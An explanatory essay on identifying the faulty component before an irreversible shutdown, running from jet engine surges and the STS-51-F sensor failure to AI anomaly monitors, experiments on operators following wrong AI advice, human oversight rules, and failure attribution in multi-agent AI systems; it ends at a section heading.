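A crew with time can reduce the suspected engine's thrust, watch the instruments and restore the thrust if the readings don't match the suspected fault. The FAA recommends a similar sequence for a surge. If the exhaust temperature keeps rising, the pilot pulls the throttle back until the engine recovers, then slowly reapplies power. If the engine surges again, it may have to stay at low power or idle. Pilots should leave an engine alone if it recovers by itself, and should not shut one down unless they have positively identified it as the faulty one.

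The advice is meant to clear the surge, but reapplying power also tests the diagnosis. The test is informative only if the crew changes one thing at a time and gives the engine time to respond. Neither the Kegworth crew nor the E-11A crew did both.

The main drawback of reducing power is the loss of thrust, which a crew may not be able to spare near the ground. In five of the 79 jet events, the specialists working with Sallee and Gibbons classified the crew's decision to reduce power on one or both engines below a safe altitude as an error. A turboprop at idle can be worse than one that is shut down, because its unfeathered propeller creates drag at low speed.

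A crew may also forget that an engine left at idle is still available. In some turboprop accidents, the pilots left an engine at idle as a precaution and then did not use it when they had to abandon the landing. Their training may have encouraged this, because instructors commonly simulate a failure by bringing an engine to idle, and the student then practises climbing away with only the other engine's power lever forward.

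The evidence for reversible tests comes mostly from accidents they might have prevented. This is weaker than a comparison of crews who used them with crews who did not, but testing has few drawbacks at a safe height.

### A colleague's agreement

Many procedures require a second pilot to agree before the first moves an irreversible control. The first pilot touches the lever, names the engine and waits. This guards well against slips, because the second pilot can see a hand on the wrong lever. It guards against misdiagnosis only if the second pilot has examined the evidence independently.

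Suppose the first pilot chooses the wrong engine in 1% of failures, and a colleague who reads the instruments independently catches 90% of these errors. The error rate falls to 0.1%. But if the colleague agrees without checking the instruments half the time, he or she catches only 45% of the errors, and the rate is 0.55%. Asking the colleague to name the failed engine before hearing the first pilot's answer would make automatic agreement less likely.

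Having a colleague check the diagnosis before a shutdown takes a few seconds. If the colleague wrongly objects to 2% of correct diagnoses, those shutdowns will be late. For most turbofan faults, the delay does little harm.

Sallee and Gibbons report poor crew coordination in carrying out the action in 21 of the 79 jet events. This suggests that checks often failed or never happened, but it does not show how many errors a proper check catches, because the data may leave out crews that caught their mistakes. A rule that both pilots must agree has no effect if one moves the lever while the other is still checking, as happened on TransAsia 235.

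People outside the cockpit can help too, although they may misunderstand what they see. The FAA notes that cabin crew can help confirm severe damage by looking for flames, smoke or a broken engine cover. Many times, though, a control tower has reported an engine fire when the flames came from a surge, and the pilots have shut the engine down unnecessarily.

### Displays that name the engine

A display can shorten the wait by doing part of the diagnosis. Several manufacturers told the group led by Sallee and Gibbons that digital engine controls could detect a surge and send a message to the cockpit. The group suggested that an "engine surge" message could be useful if it named the engine within one second during take-off. It also suggested a warning of uneven thrust and an "engine fail" message for an engine that had slowed below idle.

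Crews who reject a take-off often decide and act within two seconds of the malfunction, so a message that waits for the engine to run down may come too late, as the flame-out message did on the E-11A. Manufacturers told the group that adding faster messages to existing engines, particularly those without digital controls, would be extremely difficult if not impossible.

The same group found "no clear evidence" linking the standard of engine-failure indications to crew errors, although the FAA had reported in its 1996 letter a much lower accident rate for three-engine aircraft with a failure warning than for twin-engine aircraft without one. The FAA suggested other reasons for the difference. Losing one of two engines might alarm a crew more, and engines mounted on the wings leave less time to keep the aircraft straight. Many three-engine jets also carried a flight engineer, whose training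 covered engine malfunctions.

The group's finding reflected a lack of studies, not evidence that better displays didn't help. The group also thought warnings could sometimes make matters worse, especially during take-off.

The FAA cites earlier work in which crews were more likely to reject a take-off above the decision speed, V1, when a fire warning accompanied an engine surge. The warning may have prompted the error, but surges severe enough to trigger it may also have frightened crews more.

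Later work examined what engine displays should show. The FAA noted that the rule for engine instruments assumed that a flight engineer would be watching them. An industry team formed in July 2001 addressed the subject in response to an FAA draft (Doherty and Zaccaria, *AIA Powerplant Indications Task Team Report*). Boeing's *Engine Damage-Related Propulsion System Malfunctions*, produced under an FAA contract, examined how and why to tell a crew about engine damage and developed strategies for detecting it by combining existing sensors. Combining sensors could help a display identify the damaged engine when no single reading is conclusive. Tests with pilots would be needed to show whether this reduces wrong shutdowns.

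One simulator study shows why such tests are difficult. In 1997 William Shontz of Boeing gave pilots an unexpected high-power engine surge while they thought they were checking a terrain-avoidance procedure. According to Sallee and Gibbons, none of the pilots acted on the wrong engine, but they differed widely in what they thought had happened and which procedure they used.

The absence of wrong-engine actions is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the error is rare. If 1% of crews would choose the wrong engine, there is a 61% chance that no crew in a trial of 50 would do so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that halved the error rate, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 crews with the remedy and as many without it. With a scenario confusing enough to mislead 10% of crews, they would need about 430 in each group. Researchers could therefore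 test displays with fewer crews by using hard cases, although the results might not apply to ordinary failures.

### Practising surge and vibration

Realistic training is meant to make a pilot's first real surge less surprising and to teach pilots how the instruments behave during one. American rules required flight engineers to learn to recognise malfunctions, but Sallee and Gibbons found no equivalent requirement for pilots after airlines removed the flight engineer from the crew. Many pilots had also learned on small piston twins, where instructors taught them to identify and secure a failed engine very quickly. They could carry this habit into jets, where they rarely need to act so fast.

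To choose what pilots should practise, the FAA's team went back to the 79 jet events. Seven combinations of malfunction and flight phase accounted for 54 of them, and surge was prominent among these. But one of the most common simulator exercises was a flame-out at V1, which almost never happens in service.

Engine surges were hard to reproduce in simulators. Cockpit microphones overloaded at the first bang, and recordings from engine test sites contained echoes. As an interim measure, the team recommended a noise like a shotgun fired at close range and a distinct sideways jolt, strong enough to startle the pilots. However, the noise could disturb people training in neighbouring simulators. Further guidance on simulating engine malfunctions followed in January 2002, according to the FAA's *Engines and Propellers*.

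The team left later studies to test whether the training worked, and recommended a review of accidents and incidents in 2010. This was a significant gap, because realistic training could make pilots less startled by a bang without making them better at locating the fault. A useful test would give pilots unexpected engine surges and record which engine they chose.

Sallee and Gibbons observed that people tend to assume that training works, and usually demand stronger evidence for a design change than for training because design changes cost more. They also described a "boomerang effect", in which accidents become rarer after a safety campaign and then return to about their former rate. One-off training may therefore look more effective than it is. They proposed varying the malfunctions in pilots' regular checks, and sometimes including none, so that pilots could not prepare for a particular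 one.

Training can also cause accidents. As of 1998, practice with simulated engine failures was causing about two accidents a year worldwide, on top of about three a year in commercial service. Sallee and Gibbons recommended practicing in simulators or, where no suitable simulator existed, at a height from which the crew could recover.

### Marks, locks and challenges

Training is much less useful against slips, because the operator already knows what to do. Sallee and Gibbons concluded that designers must either prevent slips or make equipment tolerate them. In a data centre, a light on the failed disk can show the technician which one to pull. At a nuclear plant, staff can put barriers and signs around the train that must keep running, so a technician sees them before touching a valve.

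These marks are cheap, but they shift part of the risk of error from the technician to whoever places them. A barrier around the wrong train would send the technician to the one that is still needed.

An interlock is stronger because it physically or electronically blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. It could prevent the crew from cutting off fuel to an engine that seemed healthy while the other was losing thrust. But it could also block a necessary shutdown if a sensor was wrong. The group led by Sallee and Gibbons thought a softer version was worth considering, in which software would prompt the crew to recheck their choice of engine but leave the decision to them.

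Suppose the software challenges 95% of wrong shutdowns and 2% of correct ones, and crews choose the wrong engine 1% of the time. In 10,000 shutdowns, it will challenge 95 of the 100 wrong choices and 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. About two-thirds of the challenges will be mistaken, but most will delay the crew by only a few seconds. An interlock using the same information would block those 198 correct shutdowns, some of them perhaps during a fire.

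Unlike a marker, the challenge could also catch a misdiagnosis, because it compares the pilot's action with the engine readings. It would still be ineffective if crews learned to dismiss it automatically, so it would need to interrupt correct shutdowns only rarely.

### Automatic feathering

Automatic feathering removes the need for a pilot to identify a failed engine in the first seconds after take-off. The system acts quickly and does not depend on the pilot choosing the correct lever. Many such systems disarm on the second engine once they have feathered the first propeller, which limits the harm from a false signal.

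The automation is only as reliable as its signals, as the spurious feathering on TransAsia 235 showed. But a wrong automatic action need not be disastrous if the crew understands what the automation has done.

Sallee and Gibbons noted that most pilots first train in aircraft without automatic feathering, where instructors stress feathering the propeller quickly. In an aircraft that feathers the propeller automatically, this habit may lead pilots to concentrate too much on the propeller and too little on flying.

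Accident records cannot show whether automatic feathering prevents more losses than it causes, because they leave out most crews who climbed away safely. It is still likely to help on take-off, where drag from an unfeathered propeller can become dangerous before the crew has finished checking which engine has failed.

### STS-51-F

The Space Shuttle needed even faster protection, because an overheating pump in one of its three main engines could cause an explosion. Each engine had a computer that shut it down if the temperature at its fuel pump passed a limit, called the redline. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) explains that two sensors on each engine measured this temperature with very thin platinum wires. The computer could reject an impossible reading, such as one from a broken wire, but not a false reading that looked plausible.

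On 29 July 1985, the Shuttle Challenger lifted off on flight STS-51-F. According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), one of engine 1's sensors began to drift after two minutes. The other had failed by 3 minutes 41 seconds, and the computer rejected it, leaving only the drifting sensor. When its reading passed the redline two minutes later, the computer shut the engine down.

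The engine had probably been healthy. If the pump had been running hot, a valve should have opened further to give it more power, but the valve had not moved, and the pressures were normal. Both were reasons to doubt the sensor, but the computer acted on the temperature alone.

Losing the engine made the other two more important, so the system automatically switched off their redline protection. Jenny Howard, the flight controller in Houston responsible for the engines, had to judge when the protection should be on, because the consequences of losing another engine changed during the climb.

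| Time after lift-off | Situation | Redline protection on the remaining engines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min 43 s | Engine 1 shut down | Switched off automatically |
| About 7 min | Challenger could reach Europe on one engine | Switched back on at Howard's request |
| 8 min to 8 min 10 s | It could no longer lose an engine and still drop its fuel tank safely | On |
| 8 min 13 s | A sensor on engine 3 passed the redline | Howard called for it to be switched off |

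The crew followed her instruction and both engines kept running. Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned, then raised it. The mission lasted a day longer than scheduled.

The evidence that Howard's call saved the Shuttle is less certain than people often claim. According to the mission report, engine 3's other sensor stayed within its limits. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, told NASA that it was very hard to know whether the computer would have shut the engine down, though he still thought the call could have saved the Shuttle. Brian Perry, who was tracking the trajectory, said that Challenger always had somewhere acceptable to land, and that the problem was where the tank would fall.

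The sensors needed a better design. They had failed on earlier flights, and three of the six failed or drifted on STS-51-F, so redundancy within each engine gave less protection than it seemed to. The Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* reported that the high temperatures used to join the parts weakened the wire. Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, had developed a cooler process by the spring of 1984, but testing took so long that the new sensors first flew on the mission after STS-51-F.

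### Who should decide

Howard's changes to the redline protection make sense as a calculation. Suppose that, when one sensor passes the redline, the odds are 100 to 1 that the sensor is wrong and the pump is healthy. In 101 such cases, ignoring the reading would destroy one vehicle, while acting on it would shut down an engine every time.

If losing the engine leads to disaster once in 1,000 cases, acting on the reading loses about 0.1 vehicles per 100 shutdowns, so the computer should shut the engine down. If it leads to disaster once in ten cases, acting on the reading loses about ten vehicles per 100 shutdowns, so the computer should ignore it. The two choices are equally risky at about one in 100. These figures are invented, but they show why the same reading can justify opposite actions two minutes apart.

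Supporters of automation can reply that a computer could make this calculation faster than a person. It could also compare the temperature with the valve position and the pressures, and account for how many similar sensors had already failed. The argument is strong where designers know which faults to expect and have sensors that can distinguish them. Using a computer also avoids relying on a frightened crew to notice the right gauge.

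The argument for human control is that designers will not foresee every combination of faults. A person can use evidence that was never programmed into the system, such as a cabin attendant's report of flames or a type of sensor's poor record. People can also recognise that several alarms share a cause when the software handles each one separately.

However, STS-51-F is only weak evidence that pilots would do better than a computer. Howard was a specialist watching the engines while others flew the vehicle, and her team had practised a very similar shutdown three days before launch. An airline crew may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while flying the aircraft and talking on the radio.

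How work is divided between pilots and automation should depend on how much time is available and whether the action can be reversed. An automatic system should act alone when a delay of a few seconds could be disastrous, provided its designers have considered what happens if its sensors are wrong. If a turbofan surges at a safe height, the system can identify the suspected engine and even reduce its thrust, but two pilots have time to agree before anyone cuts off the fuel. Once one engine has stopped, there is a stronger case for requiring their agreement, because a second shutdown could leave the aircraft with no working engine.

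## When an AI system monitors the machinery

The Shuttle's engine computers compared each temperature with a limit that engineers had set in advance. A learned monitor instead uses a statistical model, often a neural network, that engineers train on records of the machinery running normally. The model flags readings that do not fit the pattern, so it can detect a pump drawing slightly too much current for its flow even if both readings are within their normal ranges. Operators may get an earlier warning of a real fault, but they also have to consider that the model may be wrong.

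### How a reading becomes an alarm

A monitor of this kind calculates what each reading should be, given the others. It combines the differences between the actual and expected readings into a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Many monitors also show how much each sensor contributed to the score, which is called attribution. An operator will naturally start looking for the fault at the sensor that contributed most.

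A single bad sensor can make that the wrong place to look. In this invented example, a pump has sensors for flow, motor current and bearing temperature. In past records, any increase in load that raised the current and temperature by one unit each also raised the flow by three. The monitor measures each reading as a difference from its average and estimates the load that fits all three best:

load = (3 × flow + current + temperature) / 11,

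where 11 is 3² + 1² + 1². It then expects a flow of three times the load, and a current and temperature equal to the load.

If the pump is running normally but the flow sensor reads 11 units too high, the estimated load is 3 × 11 / 11 = 3, although the true load is 0.

| Sensor | Reading | Value the monitor expects | Difference | Difference squared | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
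| Flow (faulty) | 11 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 18% |
| Current (healthy) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 9 | 41% |
| Temperature (healthy) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 9 | 41% |

The score is 22. If the threshold is 15, the monitor correctly raises an alarm, but it attributes 82% of the deviation to the two healthy sensors. The false flow reading has raised the load estimate, so the normal current and temperature look too low. An operator who trusted the attribution might suspect the motor first.

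Engineers can reduce this effect by rescaling the signals so that they all vary by the same amount. The faulty sensor then accounts for two-thirds of the score, but the healthy ones still share the other third. Leaving out each sensor in turn works better, as a satellite navigation receiver does with its satellites. The remaining two readings fit the model perfectly only when the flow sensor is left out.

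Comparing the flow, current and temperature readings identifies the one that does not fit, but not the reason. A faulty flow sensor could give the same three readings as a real rise in flow with current and temperature unchanged. The operator would need a second measurement of the flow to tell a faulty sensor from a faulty plant.

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin tested both on simulated faults in thrusters and reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. Because the faults were simulated, they could compare each attribution with the true cause, and they found both methods could attribute faults accurately. However, their models had learned from examples of those faults. A plant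 that seldom fails has few such examples, and a monitor trained only on normal operation has none.

### Plant, sensor or model

A model can also raise an alarm when the plant and all its sensors are healthy. Antonante and colleagues point out that a neural network can run without hardware or software errors and still give a wrong answer because its input is unlike anything in its training data. A pump monitor might receive such input during an unusually hot summer, after an overhaul, or when the plant switches feedstock.

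An operator who gets an alarm therefore has to decide between a plant fault, a sensor fault, unfamiliar conditions and an ordinary false alarm. The probabilities in the next table are invented, and each row is for a case where only one of these situations is present.

| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of an alarm | Situation and alarm together | Probability given an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
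| Plant fault | 2% | 95% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Sensor fault | 3% | 90% | 2.7% | 29% |
| Conditions outside the training data | 5% | 60% | 3.0% | 32% |
| None of these | 90% | 2% | 1.8% | 19% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.4% | 100% |

The plant is at fault in only one alarm out of five. An operator who switched off the suspected component after every alarm would usually disable working equipment. Even when the plant is at fault, the suspected component may be the wrong one. If it is the right one in 80% of plant faults, only 16% of all alarms would lead to a correct shutdown.

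A better threshold would not help much. If engineers eliminated every alarm in the "none of these" row without changing the others, the share of alarms caused by plant faults would rise only to 25%. Most of the remaining alarms would have real causes that do not justify stopping a pump.

The operator gains more by checking the other explanations. Suppose an independent gauge agrees with the suspect sensor 95% of the time if the sensor works and 5% of the time if it does not. If the two agree, the probability of a sensor fault drops from 29% to 2%, and the probability of a plant fault rises to 28%. If the operator then confirms that the training data covered the current conditions, the probability of a plant fault rises to 49%. The gauge comparison works only if the gauge and the sensor share no cause of failure, such as a blocked pipe that feeds both.

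Antonante and colleagues distinguish between finding an unreliable output and finding the module that produced it. They consider the first more useful while a system is running and the second more useful to designers and regulators. Likewise, a plant operator may only need to know that an alarm is unreliable to avoid shutting down a working pump. Engineers can find out later whether the fault was in the sensor or the model.

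### Control-room experiments

Researchers need to know how people respond to an AI monitor's correct and incorrect diagnoses before they can tell whether it would reduce wrong shutdowns. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators looking for cyberattacks on drones, measures these responses separately. It uses one measure for people who start with a wrong answer and switch to correct advice, and another for people who start with a correct answer and keep it when the advice is wrong. An average over all trials can hide a poor result on the second measure if most of the advice is right.

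Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues ran one of the larger control-room experiments, reported in *Managing the unexpected* (2025). Ninety-two people, mostly chemical engineering students, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant, and the analysis covered 87 of them. The first of four groups had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a filter that removed less important alarms, the third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI assistant. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which used a simulator of the same process, describes a similar assistant that displayed the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, along with a short version of the procedure.

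| Scenario | Alarm flood | Effect of adding the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of automatic pressure control | No | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Failure of the main nitrogen supply | No | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate control settings |
| Failure of temperature control, with the reactor at risk of overheating | Yes | More alarms acknowledged, but no significant gain in other measures |

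The assistant sped up recovery in the two easier scenarios, but it did not significantly reduce the error rate in any of the three. In the alarm flood, however, the group with the simple filter made significantly fewer errors than the group without it. This result deserves some caution, because Amazu and colleagues compared many measures in groups of only 21 to 23 people, and a few differences would reach significance by chance.

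The experiment varied the kind of support each group had, but not whether the AI's advice was right. It therefore shows that a correct diagnosis can save time, but it can't show how often these operators would have followed a wrong one.

Researchers who test an AI system with deliberate errors have to decide how often it should be wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a test of AI support for medical emergencies, in which 35 participants worked through 12 simulated cases. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 75%, which gave them enough errors to study without making participants distrust the system. They told participants that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. A real monitor might be right far more often, and operators might therefore trust it more. If so, such a test could underestimate how readily they would follow a rare wrong diagnosis.

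In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) gave each of thirty people an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy to help diagnose anomalies. The agent's accuracy affected people's performance but had no significant effect on their trust in it. With about ten people at each level, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on trust. But if trust does not depend on accuracy, operators will not become more careful when a monitor's performance gets worse.

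### Cockpit experiments

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) tested what pilots do when an AI system gives bad advice because it lacks an important fact. Thirty-two pilots chose where to divert in three simulated emergencies. All had a table of possible airports. One group of eight had no AI support, and another saw recommended airports. A third had continuous support, which highlighted possible problems and let pilots plan ahead during normal flight. A fourth had both recommendations and continuous support.

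In one scenario, the destination airport had closed and the system recommended Hanover, one of the airline's preferred airports. Hanover was running out of capacity because of heavy traffic, but the system had no traffic data. The table also gives the time pilots saved in a different scenario, when they chose an airport after an engine failure.

| AI support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after an engine failure, compared with no AI |
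|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations significantly increased the number of pilots who chose Hanover. The smaller increases in the other two AI groups could be due to chance. The 85-second saving is also less certain than the other two savings.

The choice of Hanover seems to have depended on how the pilots started. All five who started from the list of recommendations chose Hanover. Of the three who first worked out their own options, two thought of the traffic. Eight pilots are too few to prove the point, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who checks a recommended option using only the system's data will not find what those data leave out. Haste does not explain the choice, since the airport closure involved no time pressure and the four groups took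 about equally long to decide.

Highlights influenced pilots even when the system made no recommendation. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots without highlights treated the wet runways as unimportant, but many of those with highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they also judged the runways safe. A monitor that colours one engine's readings red could affect a diagnosis in a similar way.

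These pilots were choosing an airport, and in the engine-failure scenario they had already dealt with the engine. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) instead included a fault that pilots had to detect. Twenty-three pilots flew a simulated single-engine aircraft from a mountain airport. Some could question a chatbot, which was the 2024 language model Claude 3 Opus with access to aircraft manuals and other flying material. The others had LISA, an assistant that read the flight data and gave short warnings based on past accidents.

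On the first flight, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only visible sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the normal 2,650 to 2,700. All 11 pilots with the chatbot took off and crashed, while about 80% of those with LISA stayed on the ground. The chatbot responded only to pilots' questions, and a pilot who has not noticed a fault has no reason to ask about it. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it does not show whether the chatbot made these pilots worse at noticing the fault.

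On the second flight, the engine was healthy but the conditions were difficult. Every pilot with LISA cleared the mountains, but only four of the 11 with the chatbot did. Nine of those 11 did not use the chatbot this time. The other two asked it how to set the flaps (surfaces that change the wing's shape), received the wrong answer and crashed. The answer matched what most pilots learn on training aircraft, so it may have confirmed a false belief they already held. Arnold and colleagues concluded that the answer contributed to both crashes. They are probably right, because the wrong flap setting reduced the aircraft's performance. The numbers alone are weak evidence, because seven of the 11 pilots crashed, and two picked at random would both have crashed 38% of the time.

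Other trials of cockpit assistants have had different aims. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes an autumn 2025 simulator study of how an assistant affected 21 commercial pilots' trust, workload and awareness. Li, a researcher at Cranfield University, tested an assistant for engine failures with four professional pilots. Its design encouraged pilots to rely on it more as their workload rose, which would be dangerous if the assistant named the wrong engine. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the developers of another emergency assistant worked extensively to stop it inventing answers before testing it with 24 people from the test pilot school. That work makes the assistant safer, but it also gives researchers fewer chances to see how pilots respond to its errors.

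### Whether explanations expose a wrong diagnosis

Designers often propose having the system explain its diagnoses so that operators can spot bad ones. In a 2025 experiment by Dutta and colleagues, participants performed better overall when the agent explained its recommendations, but they also trusted it more and felt more confident.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft. The basic version described in words how likely each diagnosis was, and the advanced version gave numbers and detailed reasons. People performed worse when the AI was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those cases. However, an uncertain diagnosis is easier to question than a wrong one presented with confidence, because the AI reports its uncertainty.

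Some of the most direct evidence on wrong advice comes from medicine. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people read X-ray images before and after they saw an AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas of the image that decision was based on.

| Readers | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
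| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |

The heatmap did not prevent the losses, and students lost twice as much as participants did overall. If an AI were right in 90% of cases, these figures would still give students an average gain of about 10.7 points. A hospital could reasonably welcome that, but a plant operator might not if the few wrong answers led to shutdowns of the last working pump. The errors may also come when operators most need help. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a ship-collision experiment whose designers made the automation err more often on harder problems because they considered this realistic.

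A study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 compared AI predictions with and without explanations. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians resisted wrong AI guidance best, and performed best overall, when they saw only the prediction. People relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view. Digital Health Insights, apparently reporting on the same study, describes doctors and lay people judging images of skin lesions. Explanations written by a language model strongly influenced the lay participants, even when the explanations were wrong.

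People may also find an explanation helpful when it misleads them. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) asked 32 people to judge AI explanations of possible defects in manufactured products. Participants rated explanations from two of the systems at least partly helpful in 84% and 82% of cases. But the second system's explanations were considerably more often "misleading", meaning that people found them helpful and reached the wrong verdict.

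The odds calculation for engine symptoms suggests why explanations have such mixed effects. Suppose a monitor's diagnosis is right 80% of the time. If it gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its correct diagnoses and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation should raise the operator's confidence only to 81%. Now suppose the explanation includes a prediction the operator can check, such as a hot bearing, and the check confirms it for 95% of correct diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. A confirmed prediction should raise confidence to 95%, and a failed one should lower it to 20%.

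An explanation is therefore a useful safeguard if it leads the operator to evidence that the monitor did not use. In the pump example, an explanation that the current and temperature were too low for the estimated load would accurately describe the monitor's reasoning, but it would not reveal that the load estimate was wrong. A suggestion to compare the flow sensor with another gauge would reveal the error. The medical findings also suggest that operators should name the component they suspect before seeing the AI's answer, at least when there is time.

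### Documented and projected failures

The wrong shutdowns at Kegworth, in Taipei and over Afghanistan did not involve a learned monitor. Lufthansa 1829 did not involve one either, and its misleading maintenance message came from a fixed comparison between three sensors. So these cases do not show how often a learned monitor would identify the wrong component.

Learned perception has been involved in real accidents. Antonante and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. American investigators said an "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to the crash. It is not an example of a wrong shutdown, because the car's safety driver was not choosing between redundant components.

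The crashes in the experiment by Arnold and colleagues happened in a simulator, and the evidence in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) is even less direct. The paper documents well-written but wrong explanations from a language model in an energy-grid setting. It assumes that such explanations would mislead operators, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this in that setting. It suggests that even a study of about ten people trying to pick out the corrupted explanations would be informative.

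### What the rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but an advisory monitor in a factory may not qualify.

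These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as energy supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

Article 14 does not set a minimum rate at which operators must catch wrong advice. A company could provide an override button and a training course without testing whether operators would use the button at the right moment. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommend the stricter approach of evaluating the algorithm and its users together, including in cases where the algorithm performs poorly.

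Aircraft come mainly under separate rules issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) is a non-binding concept paper, but it is more specific about unfamiliar conditions. It asks developers to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the range for which they have established its performance, to tell users when inputs fall outside that range, and to indicate how reliable each output is.

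A warning about unfamiliar inputs would help the operator in the earlier example. If it appeared with 90% of the alarms caused by conditions outside the training data, and no others, the plant would be at fault in 28% of the alarms without a warning, compared with 20% of all alarms. Most of the alarms without a warning would still be false alarms or the result of bad sensors, so the operator would also need an independent reading.

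In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as those in power stations, factories and water systems. The voluntary guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, to make sure the plant can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails, and not to let large language models make safety decisions. It also warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need to take over. A plant could preserve those skills by having staff regularly diagnose simulated faults with the monitor switched off, and could add exercises in which the monitor attributes a fault to the wrong pump.

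## Locating faults among AI agents and their monitors

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, running code or operating other software. When several agents share a task, an orchestrator typically divides up the work, other agents browse websites or read files, and a verifier checks the result. If the task fails, engineers may give the log to another model, called a judge, to identify the agent responsible. Researchers call this failure attribution.

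The agents usually have different jobs, so one can't take over for another as a second engine can. Most of the redundancy comes from checking, because the system can survive one agent's mistake if a verifier catches it. An engineer who misdiagnoses a failure may replace or switch off a working agent and leave the faulty one in place.

### How an early mistake travels

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning task in which the accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as the cost of a two-night stay. Later agents planned the trip and checked the plan without noticing the error. The table traces a similar mistake, using prices invented for illustration and a budget of $800.

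| Step | Agent | What it did | Correct, given its input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Found a room at $150 a night | Yes |
| 2 | Accommodation | Recorded $150 as the price of both nights | No |
| 3 | Planner | Added $400 for travel and $200 for food, but wrote the total as $760 | No, out by $10 |
| 4 | Verifier | Corrected the total to $750 and approved the plan | Yes for the addition, but it missed the room price |

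The trip will actually cost $900. The verifier caught and fixed a separate, harmless mistake by the planner. An engineer who starts from the total, where the excess first appears, will suspect the planner, especially after seeing that mistake. In the real case, too, a later correction to another part of the budget left the accommodation cost wrong.

An engineer can also look too far back for a fault. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, an assistant left out a film when comparing two rankings, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. An engineer who assumed the data were wrong would have suspected the browsing agent, which had worked correctly.

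*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates an error's origin from its first visible effect, its later symptoms and the final failure. To find the origin, the engineer has to compare what each agent received with what it produced, but many logs contain only the outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably locate the fault from outputs alone in at least 21% of the cases in an earlier benchmark. When they also gave a judge the agents' inputs and a description of the system, its accuracy rose from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent at fault and from 17% to 30% in identifying the exact step.

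### Whether to name the agent or its checker

Even with a complete log, which agent is at fault depends on how the fault is defined. Zhang, Feng and colleagues look for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody repaired, which in the table is the accommodation agent's step. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If the verifier was responsible for checking prices, the system could still have recovered until step 4, so they would locate the fault in the verifier.

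Both answers are useful to an engineer. Fixing the accommodation agent prevents this mistake, while a corrected verifier may catch similar mistakes by any agent. However, a judge can lose marks on a benchmark for a diagnosis that would have helped the engineer.

People also disagree about these cases. When two annotators working for Zhang, Feng and colleagues studied the same log independently, they named the same role in 66% of comparisons and the same step in only 40%. Experts settled the differences before release, but a judge that misses the benchmark's official step may still have picked one that a careful person would choose.

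### How well judges locate the fault

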